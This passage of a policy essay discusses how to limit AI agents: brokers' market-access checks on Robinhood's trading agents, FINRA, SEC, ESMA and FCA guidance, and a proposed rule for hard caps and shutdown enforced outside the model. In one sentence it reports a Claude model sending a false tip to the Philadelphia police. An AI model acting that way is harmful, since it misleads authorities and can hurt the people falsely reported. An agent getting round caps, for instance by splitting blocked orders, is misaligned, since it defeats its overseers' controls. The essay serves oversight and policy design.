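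Robinhood's customers can connect an AI agent from any company. According to Robinhood's launch announcement (2026), the agent can trade only in a separate account, with money the customer has put there, and the customer can disconnect it at any time. The account balance caps losses as long as the agent buys shares without borrowing. It would be a weaker limit for futures, which Robinhood plans to add, because a futures trader can lose more than the deposit. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, customers can approve each trade or let the agent act alone.

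Robinhood states in its terms that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. That may affect who bears the loss from a bad investment, but under the market access rule, a registered broker must still check every order before it reaches an exchange, whether a person or an agent placed it. If a customer's agent started repeating orders as Knight's router did, a hard limit would block further orders, provided the broker had set a sensible one.

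### What regulators have said about trading agents

FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. In its December 2025 report, FINRA suggested limits on agents but said the report created no new requirements. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, published a month later, FINRA's Greg Ruppert listed trade execution among the tasks that brokers were starting to explore giving to agents.

FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, was more specific. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, FINRA suggested that firms keep agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, log agents' activity in detail, and establish clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

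Keeping agents out of trading systems would be stricter than any cap, but it is only a suggestion. It also seems to apply only to agents that firms use themselves, because extending it to customers' agents would force brokers to close products like Robinhood's. As of July 2026, FINRA had not started writing AI-specific rules, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026). FINRA had told firms to expect some eventually, on supervision and communications with customers.

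In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins called it a mistake to think that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime. He said that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they use and that the SEC will not dictate which models they choose. But he warned that if many firms adopt the same tools, "errors could propagate at an alarming speed".

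Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked Atkins for more detail in a letter of 23 June containing 13 questions. They asked whether the SEC had required limits on funding or order size for trading agents, what AI developers owe to investors, and whether Congress needs to pass a new law. They asked for answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published any.

The law is less settled on who is responsible for an agent's decisions. An agent that recommends trades may be giving investment advice, which normally requires registration, but it is unclear whether the adviser would be the developer or the broker. Some offences also depend on intent, such as spoofing, which is placing an order intending to cancel it before it trades. LexBlog notes that the CFTC's staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing law covers AI, without explaining how to find intent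 in an agent. A limit on orders avoids this problem because it applies regardless of intent.

#### Europe and Britain

The European Union's markets regulator has given the most detailed guidance. It reviewed firms' checks on orders after the flash crash in Nordic shares in May 2022, which Citigroup's mistaken basket had set off. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) followed in February. Several of its points suit AI agents well:

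- A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules.
- A firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must run its own checks, separate from the client's, and only that firm may change the settings.
- Traders must not get around a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.
- A firm must test an algorithm again after any material change, including retraining, and watch for small changes that add up to a large one.
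- A firm must be able to suspend an outside algorithm without the supplier's consent.

ESMA also counts trading as algorithmic if a computer chooses the timing, price or quantity of an order, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. So a firm can't avoid the rules by adding human approval. The briefing is not legally binding, but it explains laws that firms must follow.

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, is also relying on its existing rules. *The Mills Review*, which it published in July 2026, warned that as agents gain autonomy, the risk shifts from harm within one firm to harm across the whole system. According to Chmiel, the review based its approach on existing duties, including a regime that holds senior managers responsible for their parts of a firm. The review proposed giving the FCA its own AI tools to detect system-wide risks, which would help only if someone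 could act quickly on what the tools detected.

### An error that every broker would let through

The checks at each broker work best when one customer's agent goes wrong. They may miss an error that many customers' agents make together. Suppose a widely used model misreads a news story and concludes that a healthy company is bankrupt:

- Agents that react: 100,000, each selling $2,000 of shares its customer owns
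- Total sales: 100,000 × $2,000 = $200 million
- Sales at each of ten brokers: 10,000 orders worth $20 million

Every order is small and at a normal price. The customers own the shares, so they need no credit. No broker would have an obvious reason to block any of the orders, and none could see what was happening at the other nine brokers. Price bands would probably be the first control to take effect, and only if the price fell quickly.

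This would be single-action propagation if one update to the model had caused the misreading. The company that released the update could identify the common cause and withdraw the update, but the market access rule doesn't cover that company. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes the same concern in Britain, where firms' reliance on similar models and suppliers could lead to herding and common points of failure.

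The example probably exaggerates the danger, because customers give their agents different instructions and choose different models. People also sell together when they read the same false story, but they react at different speeds, which gives someone a chance to correct the story. 100,000 agents could all sell within seconds.

### Who else could act as the gateway

Outside trading, the closest equivalent to a broker is the business that deploys the agent. It decides which tools the agent can use, holds the credentials and knows what normal activity looks like, so it is best placed to set the caps. Making the business responsible for its agent would also follow the principle that Atkins and ESMA apply to financial firms.

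But a shop needs no licence to use an agent, so no regulator can threaten to take one away. There are also far more such businesses than brokers, and some would set their limits too high, as Merrill and Citigroup did. An individual who connects an agent to a brokerage account is the one deploying it, and few individuals can judge whether its controls work.

Far fewer companies provide models than use them to run agents, so providers are easier to supervise. A provider that runs a model on its own servers handles every request to it, and can release a new version in stages or withdraw a faulty one from all its customers at once. But it is poorly placed to cap an agent's actions, because it may not know whether a refund is justified or even whether the business paid it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, has even less control, because anyone can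 then run a copy on their own computers, where the company can neither see it nor stop it.

Payment companies can see the amount and recipient of every payment they handle, and they are already subject to financial regulation. A card reserved for one agent is a simple and effective gateway. Robinhood offers such a card with a spending limit that only the customer can change, and the customer can delete the card if something goes wrong. However, the limit restricts only spending on that card.

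Cloud companies rent out the computers on which many agents run, including agents built on open models. They could cut off an agent that nobody else can stop. But they see only computing and network traffic, so judging whether each action makes sense would mean reading their customers' private data. Closing a hospital's cloud account to stop one agent could also shut down everything else the hospital runs there. Cloud companies are therefore better suited to emergency shutdowns than to everyday limits.

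The companies that own operating systems and apps control the last step before many actions take effect. An e-mail service can cap recipients per day for every agent that uses it, whoever built the agent. An operating system can make agents ask for each permission separately. The main objection is that some of these companies sell agents of their own and could use safety limits to hold back competitors. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare raised the same kind of objection about the Windows kernel.

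A service may also be unable to tell an agent from a person if the agent logs in with the person's password and clicks through the same screens. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because every order carries a code that identifies the broker behind it.

These controls are probably best divided among several parties, as markets divide theirs between brokers and exchanges. Model providers would release changes in stages, and the services that receive agents' requests would enforce caps. The business that deploys the agent would choose the caps and be responsible for the result.

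### How current AI laws compare with the reforms

The main AI laws in the United States apply mostly to companies that develop the most capable models, and they make those companies answerable more than they limit how far an error can spread:

| Measure | Main requirement | Closest earlier reform | Does it limit the spread of an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | Regulation SCI's policies and reports | No |
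| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Regulation SCI's policies and reports | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits | The market access rule's annual review | No, but an audit may find a weak limit |
| EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Approval by a second person | Partly, if the person notices in time |
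| White House commitments of September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | Annual review and certificate | Not yet clear |
| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary standards | Technical standards for alerts | Only if companies or regulators adopt them |

The state laws were written for much larger disasters than a run of mistaken refunds. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It gives companies 15 days to report incidents, and New York's law gives them 72 hours. These reports may help other companies learn from incidents, but they would not stop an error while it is spreading, even under Britain's proposed 24-hour deadline.

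Illinois's audits could be more useful than Knight's internal reviews, because an outsider has less reason to assume that the controls work. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework will find nothing wrong if that framework sets no limit on what the developer's agents can do.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring that people be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. If a system identifies people from a distance, for instance by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until as late as December 2027. They would not cover most trading agents because, according to ESMA, the act does not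 currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. The EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

Under the White House commitments, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards included caps or staged release, they would come closer to the market access rule than any of the state laws do. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company could drop a standard that cost it too much business.

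NIST, the US standards agency, has been working on how agents can identify themselves and show what they have permission to do. A standard could let an e-mail service or a bank recognise an agent and apply the right cap, much as the broker's code does on an exchange, though it would not limit anything by itself.

### Whether agents need their own access rule

The case for relying on sector rules is that a regulator who knows an industry can best judge what limit is reasonable there. A suitable cap on a shop's refunds is no guide to how many prescriptions a hospital's agent should be able to change. Vijay Dewan, in *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats*, praised FINRA for treating generative AI as one more tool within firms' existing controls instead of writing new rules for it. Rules that don't mention a technology can also last longer, because regulators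 don't have to rewrite them whenever the technology changes.

General laws fill some of the gaps between sector-specific rules. In March 2026, Britain's competition and consumer regulator issued guidance on agents that deal with consumers. According to Duane Morris, the regulator stressed transparency, human oversight and building compliance into the agent from the start.

One argument against relying on sector regulators is that some actions fall outside every sector's rules. A Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police through an ordinary web form, and no broker or bank could check it first. Sector rules can also push an activity towards the companies that face the fewest of them. Robinhood's chief legal officer, Daniel Gallagher, has pointed out that AI companies face lighter requirements than brokers when they give personal investment advice, according to PaymentsJournal's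 *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Buy Stocks for Users*. Robinhood competes for those customers, but British officials share the concern. The Mills Review asked the FCA to examine general-purpose models that operate outside its rules, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*.

An access rule for agents could borrow the structure of the SEC's rule. A business that lets an agent act on other people or their property would have to:

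1. set hard limits on the total its agents can do, counting all copies together
2. enforce those limits outside the model, where the agent can't change them
3. keep a way to stop every copy at once
4. test each year whether the limits would stop a plausible mistake

As with the SEC's rule, the business would choose the numbers and might set them too high.

#### The cost to small developers

The limits themselves can be cheap, as Khan's four-line counter showed. Written policies, audits and legal advice cost much more, and the cost doesn't shrink with the size of the company. If compliance cost $200,000 a year, it would take:

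- 0.04% of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million
- 20% of the revenue of a company with sales of $1 million

New York's law avoids this by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold makes sense for a law about the most capable models, but it would be a poor one for an access rule, because a company with ten employees can build an agent that e-mails a million people. It would be better to base the duties on what an agent can do, such as how much money it can move in a day or how many people it can reach. A small company could then avoid the heavier duties by giving its agent a lower cap, which would also make the agent safer.

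#### The effect on open models

A rule that made model developers responsible for every agent built on their models would be very hard for developers of open models to meet. They can't enforce a cap on someone else's computer, so they might stop publishing weights. Researchers and small companies would then depend more on a few large providers, and a fault at one of them would affect more people.

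If the duty fell on the business that deploys the agent, the same rule could cover open and closed models. Someone could run an open model privately and ignore the rule, but they would need a bank to move money and an e-mail service to reach a million people, so caps at those services would still apply. The caps would not protect files on that person's own computer, but an error there would usually harm only them.

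Sector regulators should probably continue to lead where they already control a gateway, as the SEC does. Elsewhere, there is a good case for a narrow access rule that covers only agents able to reach many people or do something irreversible. A regulator could start with payment and bulk e-mail services, which are relatively few and can already count the payments and messages they handle.
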